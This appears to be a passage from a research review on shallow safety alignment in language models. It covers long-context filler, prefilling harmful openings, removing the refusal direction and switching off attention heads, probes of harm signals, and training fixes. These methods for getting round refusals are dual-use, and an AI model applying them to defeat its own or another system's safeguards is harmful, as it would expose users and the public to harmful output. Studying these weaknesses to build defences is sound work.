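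The averages hide large differences between models. For inferred aims, the safe rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 91% without filler to 40% at 64,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, going from 75% to 71%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next rose from 44% to 60%. Long contexts can also lower the safe rate for stated aims, as with Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%.

Fu and colleagues also checked whether the models were failing to understand the longer texts. They asked gpt-oss-20b to infer harmless aims from information scattered through texts of the same lengths. At 64,000 tokens, it inferred 95% to 100% of them, but its safe rate on the harmful aims was only 40% to 53%, depending on how the information was connected. Poor comprehension therefore does not easily explain its failures on harmful aims.

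More reasoning before the answer helped, especially in long contexts. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b's safe rate on inferred aims was 12% with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. At 16,000 tokens, the smaller model's written reasoning showed far fewer failures to recognise the harm as effort increased. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, but this result also suggests that recognising the harm was more of a problem than finding the information.

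### Ordinary errors in long contexts

Models also give more wrong answers as contexts grow. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about generated documents, with the correct answers known in advance. Among the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. The changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a small gain in one very weak model.

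Some questions were about people, things or details that were not in the documents, and the right response was to say that the information was missing. For 19 of the 26 models, the lowest rate of invented answers was higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The median change across all 26 was an increase of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had rates of at least 10%. Zhipu AI's GLM 4.6 rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000. Endless repetition also became more common at longer lengths, mostly under greedy decoding.

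These questions resemble safety tests because the model has to decline to answer, although nothing harmful is involved. The ability to decline and the ability to find facts were not closely related. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions whose answers were in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of questions that had no answer.

Some ordinary errors seem to come from length itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With about 30,000 tokens in the context, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on the test was 24% lower than without filler. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when they blocked the model from attending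 to the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed.

This effect could explain part of the classifiers' 18-point loss on repeated passages. The effect was usually smaller in the large commercial models of the time. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on the multiple-choice test. A Gemini model's mathematics score rose by 6 points.

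### How much of the safety loss is a general loss of competence

Fu and colleagues found a 13-point fall in safe responses and Roig found a 10-point fall in accuracy, but they used different models, context lengths and tasks, so the similar size of the losses doesn't mean they have the same cause. A general loss of competence should also make a model worse at harmful tasks. When detailed harmful answers become more common as the context grows, the model must have lost its ability to recognise harm, or its tendency to act on that recognition, faster than its ability to carry out the task.

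Distinguishing a loss of safety from a general decline in ability requires harmless tasks of matching difficulty at every length. The agent study included such tasks, and general decline explains much of the change in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. Fu and colleagues found that comprehension stayed high on harmless controls while safety fell, which suggests a loss specific to safety, but they ran these controls on only a few of the 15 models. Lu and colleagues had no such control, so their results could reflect both.

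These experiments suggest that irrelevant text can weaken safety, but usually less than related text does. For plainly stated requests, the effect is often small until the context is very long. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and they differed so widely that newer models may not behave the same way. None of the experiments held the opening of the response fixed while changing the amount of filler, so they cannot show whether filler only makes a refusal less likely to begin or also changes what follows.

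## Experiments on the first tokens of a response

When an experiment adds text to the context, the model still generates the opening of its response, so the context and the opening usually change together. Researchers can also fix the opening and record what follows. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and their results are the main evidence for shallow safety alignment.

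They contrast shallow alignment, which changes mainly the first few tokens, with deep alignment, in which the model can recover after a response has begun harmfully. The distinction comes from the way a model builds up a response. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Then

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer rare by lowering either the chance that the model starts it or the chance that the model completes it once started. Suppose a shallow model produces the harmful opening 0.1% of the time and completes the answer 90% of the time after that. A deeper model produces the opening 3% of the time and then completes the answer 3% of the time. Both give the harmful answer 9 times in 10,000, so an ordinary safety test would rate them as equal. But if something else supplies the opening, the shallow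 model completes the answer 90% of the time and the deeper model 3%.

### From stock phrases to a shortcut

The tests used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned version of the Llama model, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Because the refusals are so uniform, training could produce nearly all of them just by making a few opening phrases more likely.

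Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with these phrases to test whether the phrases alone were enough. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model continues that pattern. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its responses. This doesn't show that real safety training works that way. The aligned models also gave fewer harmful answers than the base models when both started with the same words. After "I apologize", the aligned models gave none, compared with about 14% for the base models. Something beyond the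 opening must account for that gap, although the gap shrank to one or two points with the longest phrase.

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model at each token of harmful answers to find out whether training had produced the shortcut. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

If the two models make similar predictions after the first few tokens, an aligned model should continue a harmful answer once it has begun. To test this, the researchers began the aligned models' responses with the first tokens of harmful answers and let the models continue. The harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40, so 5 tokens had about three quarters of the effect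 of 40.

### How far these results support the claim

The KL result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a choice made at the start of a response will always show its largest difference there. Suppose an aligned model refuses a request 99% of the time and its base model 30% of the time, the first token always reveals which it will be, and training changed nothing else. The divergence at the first token is

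$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.30}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.70}\approx1.14$$

and at every later token it is zero. This holds whether the network has merely memorised a phrase or has worked out in detail what the request is for. A model trained to answer English questions in French would probably produce a similar curve along an English answer, since the first word or two settle the language. The curve would reveal nothing about how good its French was.

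The low divergence later in the response is also hard to interpret because the harmful answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused, and Llama-2-7B-Chat would hardly ever write such text itself. Fifty tokens of fluent harmful instructions are strong evidence of a compliant writer, so under the mixture account, even a model whose safety training affected tokens well past the opening might predict more of the same. The measurement is informative about prefilling, where a model also continues harmful text it didn't write, but it may not describe the harmful answers that a model reaches by itself after a long conversation.

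In another test, Qi and colleagues sampled responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat under a range of randomness settings, without using text from another model. It answered 54.9% of the requests harmfully. They suggest that random sampling sometimes fails to produce the opening refusal phrase and that nothing later in the response corrects this. But more randomness affects every token, so the opening may not be the only cause.

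The prefilling rates are also hard to reconcile with the strict claim that safety depends only on the first five tokens. Prefilling 35 more tokens of a harmful answer should then have made no difference, but it raised the rate of harmful responses by 15 points. Even after 40 tokens, 43% of responses did not count as harmful. The model may have broken off the harmful answer in some of these, while others may have been too poor to do harm. Running the base model from the same openings would help to separate the two.

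Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and Gemma-7B from 2024, and both are small by current standards, but later models have the same weakness. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 downloadable models from six providers and found that all of them were vulnerable to prefilling.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling

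A company that runs a model on its own computers can block prefilling, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot, because anyone who runs the model controls the text it continues from. Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, *Prefill Claude's response*, presented prefilling as a way to control an answer's format or keep Claude in character during role-play. Anthropic still offered it in October 2025, except in extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

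According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company extended prefilling to responses that use tools in January 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling. A request with a prefilled response returns an error on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June, and can return one on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October.

The reason given in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is that the models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so they no longer need prefilling for most of its former uses. For example, developers used it to avoid unnecessary refusals, which Anthropic now considers less of a problem. The guide does not cite preventing harmful answers as a reason. The shift to models that always reason before they answer may have played a part, since prefilling never worked with extended thinking, but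 that is a guess.

The change prevents developers from writing the opening of a response for the newer Claude models to continue. Developers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, so researchers can still use invented exchanges to study the many-shot effect. Earlier Claude models still accept prefilling, but outside researchers can no longer repeat the prefilling experiments on the newer ones through the ordinary developer interface. Evidence about those models will have to come from Anthropic or from evaluators with special access.

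### A single opening token as a defence

If fixing the opening of a response can produce harmful answers, it should also be able to prevent them. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with one token in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They call the first few tokens of a model's refusals "safety trigger tokens". To identify them, they collected 72 refusals from each model, two for each of 36 harmful requests, and counted the opening tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 87.5% of its refusals with "I", and Vicuna-7B, another early open chat model, began 86.1% that way. Six other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, began every refusal with "I".

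Gu and colleagues see this as a sign that advanced models rely on a shallow shortcut, but it is weak evidence. Most refusals in English start with "I", and a model that had analysed a request thoroughly would probably phrase its refusal the same way.

Their defence samples the first token of every response from the openings they had counted, so it is nearly always "I", and the model generates the rest. They tested it on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters against eight known methods of getting past safeguards. On average across the eight methods, the harmful-response rate fell from 78.5% to 8% in Vicuna, from 50.8% to 15% in Qwen2.5 and from 11% to 1% in Llama 2. These rates rely on a crude test that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. But GPT-4's ratings of harm also fell, for example from 2.86 to 1.60 on a five-point scale for Qwen2.5.

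The defence also applies to harmless requests, where it did little damage. Llama 2's average score for answer quality fell from 4.11 to 4.05 out of 5. On harmless requests that look risky, refusals rose by one or two percentage points in three of the models, but from 12.0% to 20.8% in Gemma 2. Programming scores fell more, because the answer has to be pure code. Qwen2.5 solved 63% of the problems instead of 72%, even after the researchers had removed the extra words. Fixing more tokens reduced Llama 2's usability by about 11% with two tokens and 24% with four, while safety barely improved.

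A little arithmetic shows how such an ordinary word can stop harmful answers and leave harmless ones mostly alone. Suppose that 95% of a model's refusals open with "I" but only 1% of its helpful answers do, and that a misleading context has cut the chance of a refusal to 10%. Once "I" is in place, the chance of a refusal is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.01\times0.90}\approx91\%$$

For a harmless request that the model would refuse one time in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 1%. The fixed token amplifies a distinction the model already makes between the two requests. The model must still distinguish them after the first token, because "I" can begin an offer of help as easily as a refusal.

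Gu and colleagues prefer the explanation that the token activates a safety state learned in training. To check this, they fixed the opening to "Hi" instead. Under one of the eight methods, Vicuna's harmful-response rate was 88% with no defence, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with "I". For Llama 2, the rates were 18%, 18% and 0%. The choice of word clearly matters, but this follows from the arithmetic without any special state, since "Hi" fits a refusal and a helpful answer about equally well. Vicuna's partial drop probably came from "Hi" displacing an agreeing phrase that would otherwise have opened the response.

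These experiments also come close to the most important test of the shallow account, which is to vary the context while keeping the opening the same. Every Qwen2.5 response in the defended condition began with "I", but the harmful-response rate ranged from 0% to 38% depending on which of the eight methods had shaped the context. So the context still had a large effect after the first token. This evidence isn't decisive, because a refusal may only become distinct at the second or third token. A stricter test would fix five or ten tokens of a neutral opening.

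In one example, Llama 2 opened with a cheerful offer to help and then declined the harmful request. One response is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model can still refuse after an agreeing phrase. The start of an actual harmful answer, which Qi and colleagues used, seems to commit a model more strongly.

### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right, so the first tokens of a response are also the first generated. Researchers therefore cannot tell from experiments on these models whether the opening matters because of its position or because it was generated first. They can separate the two in diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to study refusals in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

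These models start from a row of blanks, 128 of them in the main experiment. At each step the network takes in the request and the whole row and predicts a token for every blank. The software keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. If $C_t$ is the set of blanks that it fills at step $t$, the token at position $i$ becomes

$$x_{t-1}^{i}=\begin{cases}\hat{x}^{\,i} & \text{if } i\in C_t\\[2pt] x_t^{i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

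where $\hat{x}^{\,i}$ is the network's prediction and the steps count down to zero, when no blanks remain. A word near the end may be in place before the opening exists, and it can then influence the words in front of it.

Wang and colleagues put a short refusal or agreeing phrase in the input before generation began, and varied its position. They tested both phrases in base and aligned models. The table gives harmful-response rates for the pairings in which the phrase goes against the model's usual behaviour.

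| Model | Phrase | No phrase | At token 1 | At token 32 | At token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | Refusal | 86% | 8% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream base | Refusal | 66% | 11% | 36% | 60% |
| LLaDA aligned | Agreement | 1% | 94% | 51% | 30% |
| Dream aligned | Agreement | 2% | 74% | 20% | 5% |

The phrase was always in place before generation began, so the differences between the last three columns come from its position. An opening phrase had by far the largest effect. Wang and colleagues also conclude that decisions made early in generation matter wherever they appear in the response. That fits the results for LLaDA, whose aligned version went from 1% to 30% harmful responses when the phrase was placed three quarters of the way through. In Dream, a phrase placed that late changed little.

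Even for LLaDA, the table may be weaker evidence about order than it seems. In one of the two responses that Wang and colleagues reproduce, an aligned model began with a normal refusal, reached the agreeing phrase, and then gave harmful instructions. In the other, a base model complied with the request until it reached the refusal phrase, then changed course. In both, the phrase redirected only the text after it, much as it would in a model that writes from left to right. If most responses were like this, a later phrase would have less effect simply because less text followed it. The aligned model's response also counts against the idea that the opening decides everything, since it began with a refusal and still became harmful.

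A second experiment tested more directly whether order matters. At a chosen step, the software looked for a position where "sorry" or "can't" was already the network's top prediction and fixed the word there. In the base models, doing this in the earliest steps lowered the harmful-response rate, but when the word was fixed after step 8, the rate drifted back towards its usual level. A refusal word therefore seems to help most while most of the response is still undecided. The effect could also have weakened partly because the software left a response alone if no refusal word was the top prediction at that step, which may have happened more often at later steps.

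When diffusion models refuse without any intervention, the refusal words they predict early mostly also appear near the start of the response. "Sorry" and "can't" were most often the top predictions within the first 8% of the steps and the first 2% to 8% of the positions. Stock phrases are as common as in ordinary models. About 97% of LLaDA's safe responses to one set of harmful requests followed the same pattern. Most refusals in the training text presumably come at the beginning of a response, although diffusion models could learn to refuse anywhere in one.

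LLaDA and Dream often predicted refusal words while generating unsafe answers but did not include them in the text. Wang and colleagues tracked a list of these words over the first 16 positions. At some step, one of them was the top prediction in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's. The software put such a word in the text in only 4% and 2% of those answers, compared with 98% and 100% of the safe ones. The refusal signal lasted about 7 steps in LLaDA's unsafe answers and 21 in its safe ones.

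The figures of 96% and 98% probably overestimate how often the models came close to refusing. Dream's list includes words such as "really", "information" and "important", which appear in many answers that are not refusals. Wang and colleagues removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but they used responses to programming tasks, where such words are rare.

They also tried to keep refusals from fading with a rule that fixes a refusal word early if the signal stays strong for three steps in a row. On one benchmark, the harmful-response rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics. If lost refusals were the main cause of unsafe answers, the improvement in LLaDA would probably have been larger, unless most of the signals were too weak or too brief to trigger the rule.

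## Measurements inside the network and along its reasoning

Diffusion models often predict refusal words while they write harmful answers, so the network still has some tendency to refuse. Researchers look for a similar signal in ordinary models by measuring their internal activations as they write. If a model detects harm in an answer it has already begun, safety training has taught it more than a few stock opening phrases for refusals, and it fails because of how it uses that information.

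### Hidden states, probes and the refusal direction

At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". It gives each entry a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

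$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Training a probe leaves the network itself unchanged.

A related tool is the refusal direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe how Arditi and colleagues found it in 2024. They took the hidden states at the tokens between the user's request and the response, and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $v$, and $h\cdot v$ measures how strongly a hidden state points along it. Researchers can remove the direction by replacing each hidden state with

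$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and others made the same calculation at the last token of the request itself and got a different direction, which reflects whether the model represents the request as harmful rather than whether it is about to refuse.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a request is in French, which may have no effect on whether the model refuses. To find out whether a signal matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the response changes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports only behaviour because the researchers withdrew their result about the network's internals, which relied on a correlational probe.

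### Reopening the assistant's turn

In a chat, a few special tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn. They normally appear once per response, just before its first word. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted them partway through the responses of nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families.

They cut about 33,000 responses to 500 tokens each and temporarily inserted the markers after every 25 tokens. Probes that read the hidden state at a marker distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes that read the last ordinary token did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of response were hard to separate immediately after the request, but became easier to separate at the markers as the response went on.

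The markers also changed what the models wrote. The researchers started responses with up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. With 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of four test sets, but it refused 79% to 94% when the markers followed the harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% as the harmful text grew, and opening a new assistant turn brought it back to at least 90% at every length.

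The markers contain no information about harm, so the model must have been able to recognise it without them. They signal the start of a turn, where most refusals in safety training occur, and the network seems to have learned to act on detected harm there. In the middle of a response, it mostly continues the text. Alignment may therefore be shallow in how the model expresses refusals, while its ability to recognise harm extends much further into the response.

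The experiment shows that a model can detect harm when it reaches a new turn, but not that it detected the harm while writing. The hidden state at a marker doesn't exist until someone inserts the marker, when the network computes it from all the text up to that point. In one Gemma 2 response that Zhang and colleagues traced in detail, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the reinserted markers.

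Another possible explanation for the near-perfect accuracy is that the probe learned partly to recognise the writer of the harmful texts. According to the paper's appendix, a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer harmfully wrote both the harmful training texts and the harmful openings in the tests. The harmless texts came from public collections.

A better test used text the models wrote themselves under four known jailbreak methods. Every 25 tokens, the researchers either inserted the markers and let the model write up to 20 tokens, or ran the probe and stopped generation if the probe detected harm. The table gives the average share of 50 harmful requests that passed every check without a refusal or a stop.

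| Model | No checks | Markers inserted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 31.5% | 5% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 60% | 2% |

The probe evidently works on the models' own writing too. The probe's column reports a detection rate, because an outside program stops the text and the model never refuses. The markers give the model many chances to refuse. With a 5% chance of refusing at each check, a model would refuse at least once in 16 checks 56% of the time. Even so, Ministral failed to refuse in 60% of cases, while the probe missed only 2%. In Ministral, information about harm was available at the start of a new turn but often had no effect on what the model wrote.

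### The harm signal during a response

Chua and colleagues looked for the signal in ordinary response tokens, without inserting anything. They compared three known jailbreak methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before the response began, one method left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal, another did the reverse, and the third lowered both. During the harmful response, both signals were strong for two of the methods and moderate for the other. They conclude that a model detects harmful content while generating it, even when it did not detect the harm in the request.

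That conclusion may be too strong. They calculated the harm direction for responses by comparing hidden states during harmful and harmless text. A model has to represent what a text is about to continue it, so a high reading along this direction may reflect only a harmful topic. They also took each method's reading at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high values.

How separate the harm and refusal signals are seems to depend on where researchers measure them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions nearly coincided around layer 12 of 32 and were close to perpendicular at layer 27. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the two were partly distinct and that harmfulness stayed easier to read than refusal over several turns of conversation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found them closely aligned where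 both could be estimated. It also found that harm stayed readable when a request arrived through a software tool, although models refused such requests less often.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether the harm signal can influence a response already under way. The main experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the response began with an agreeing phrase, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A probe on the last token of the request still classified those requests as harmful, but the phrase could not have affected that result, because it came after the token and attention runs only backwards.

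Kwon then added the harm direction to the hidden states of the response, over a window covering the agreeing phrase and the next 18 tokens. Each half of the window was about 11 tokens long. Adding the direction over the first half raised refusals to 42%, about as much as adding it over the whole window. Adding it to the first token alone gave 9%, and adding it over the second half at double strength gave 6%. An unrelated direction of the same size gave 14% on average, so perhaps a third of the effect came from simply disturbing the network. These results suggest that the critical stretch is short but longer than one token.

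In a further test, Kwon blocked the early part of the response from attending to the agreeing phrase, this time in a base model. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, whereas blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A base model has no safety training to override, so most of the phrase's effect probably comes from the model's ordinary tendency to continue the preceding text.

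### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

A reasoning model's first tokens belong to its chain of thought, not its answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models: two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger model's output.

They first tested whether the reasoning affects the model's decision to comply. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the model decided before it started to reason, scores for the same request would vary as much within one chain as across all five, but in all four models they varied less within a chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within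 a chain was only 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the score.

To find where in the reasoning the outcome was settled, they split each chain into sentences. They kept the first sentence and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. Once the ten answers agree, the sentences kept so far determine the outcome. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because different chains led to opposite outcomes.

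In the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the answers often agreed after a single sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape gradually during the reasoning.

In some reasoning models, the dependence on the opening has moved from the answer to the chain of thought, while in others it is much weaker. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. The 32 requests also do not show how often the opening determines whether a model refuses, because the selection excluded every request that a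 model consistently refused or answered.

Removing the refusal direction from all four models increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in models that answer directly. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems more entangled with other abilities, and a single direction captures less of it.

### The refusal signal as reasoning begins and ends

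Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, followed the signal from one token to the next. They compared three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families. At token $t$, the strength of the signal is

$$S_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $v_l$ the refusal direction in layer $l$, which they had extracted from the chat model. While reading a harmful request, the two kinds of model gave fairly similar values. At the first generated token, the signal stayed high in the chat models and dropped in the reasoning models.

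The size of the drop varied widely between models. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap between the paired models widened at that token, relative to the average strength of the signal, and found 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion one and 20% for the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model had the smallest drop but gave harmful answers to more requests than the 8-billion model (49% against 37%), so the drop is at best part of the explanation.

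The 8-billion model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests, while the 7-billion model stayed fairly stable. Part of the drop may reflect how these models start their reasoning, which is nearly always with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. Yang and colleagues built the refusal direction from the parts of the chat model that favour "I" over "Sure" as the next token. A model about to write "Okay" could therefore score low on that measure even if it later refuses.

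Their interventions are more persuasive. They fixed the opening words of the reasoning, added the refusal direction at the first generated token only, or trained a single artificial token for that position. The table gives harmful-response rates on one set of requests.

| Change where reasoning begins | 7-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 37% |
| One word about safety | 20% | 4% |
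| Eight-token phrase about safety | 25% | 11% |
| Refusal direction added | 15% | 7% |
| Trained token | 5% | 2% |

Changing one token can therefore alter the outcome of a long chain of thought. The token's position also mattered. When they trained a token for the front of the user's request instead, the rates were 65% and 42%, no better than with no token. The token at the start of the reasoning also made the models more cautious in general, and wrong refusals on a test of harmless requests rose from 13% to 37% in the 7-billion-parameter model. All the fixed words were about safety, so replacing "Okay" with a neutral word might have brought some of the benefit.

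In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it to every token. In poorly aligned models, including the same distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the predicted refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then fell sharply at the closing tokens, just before the answer. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no fall.

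The two results don't necessarily conflict. Yin and colleagues stretched every chain of thought to the same length before averaging, which could hide a dip at a single token. Their probe may also have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chats. A high score in the middle of the reasoning would then mean that the reasoning is about something harmful, not that the model is likely to refuse.

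They did intervene at the final drop by switching off the attention heads that lowered the score most. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful responses to below 10%, from about 32% in the two distilled models on one of the tests. This shows that those heads contribute to harmful answers, whatever the probe was measuring. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the refusal signal weakens as reasoning grows longer.

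### Readings and interventions

Chua and colleagues' account of harm signals during a response rests only on measurements, as does the claim that a refusal signal stays high through the middle of a chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues inserted markers, and Yamaguchi and colleagues held sentences fixed. These changes to the text show that position and wording affect refusal, but not which internal signal is responsible. Yang and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Kwon also changed the network's internal state directly, as did Yamaguchi and colleagues when they removed the refusal direction.

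Interventions can also mislead. Kwon at first replaced the entire hidden state at the start of a response with the average state for harmful requests, and refusals returned to 100%. But the average state for harmless requests had the same effect, because any large disturbance stopped the model from continuing the agreeing phrase, and it then went back to refusing. Without the harmless-request comparison, the result would have seemed to prove that the harm signal causes refusal.

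Removing weights gives the clearest evidence that a model's ability to recognise harm is separate from its ability to produce it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting the weights most involved in harmful answers greatly reduced such answers but left the model's ability to detect and explain harm largely intact. The reduction held even when the researchers bypassed refusal, so more frequent refusal alone does not explain it.

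Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found a similar gap between recognition and refusal in models that save computation by skipping layers for some tokens. On one test, a layer-skipping version of Llama gave harmful answers to 42% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the full model. Harm was detectable in the earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could still determine whether the response was safe.

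## Training experiments that try to extend safety past the first tokens

Safety training mostly changes the opening of a response, and researchers have looked for the cause in the training examples, because a model learns from them when to refuse. If the examples are the cause, training on different ones should produce a model that can also stop partway through a harmful answer. Several teams have tried this, mostly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

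### Why ordinary training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues point to a gap in both main stages of safety training. The people who write responses for supervised fine-tuning have no natural reason to write half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for what follows one.

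As training succeeds, the model has fewer chances to learn how to recover from a bad start. Suppose 1 in 100 of its responses to harmful requests starts badly. Then 50,000 responses include 500 that could teach it to recover. If the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, the same number of responses includes only five.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for a cause in the training process. Training adjusts a model's weights along a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most improve its predictions. They argue that early tokens produce stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through long chains of earlier text.

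This argument seems too general. Pretraining also uses next-token prediction, and base models learn to predict the thousandth token of a document well. Bach and colleagues also mainly present differences in predictions rather than gradient measurements. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 later.

One of their experiments suggests that safety training still affects the model's predictions after the first few tokens. At each step, they lowered the score of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap. When the response already began with four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the harmful-response rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method amplifies differences between the two models, so it could not have restored refusals if the models had been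 identical from the fifth token on.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers. The gradients were much larger for the first few tokens, but the aligned model also assigned those tokens the lowest probability. Gradient size may therefore depend on how unexpected a token is rather than on its position.

### The autoregressive consistency theorem

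*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) builds a theorem on this idea. "Autoregressive" describes a model that generates each token from those before it. The theorem assumes that a base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a response is under way, whether that response is a refusal or a harmful answer. For any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ such that, for every later position $t$,

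$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)>1-\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ a response to it from the training data.

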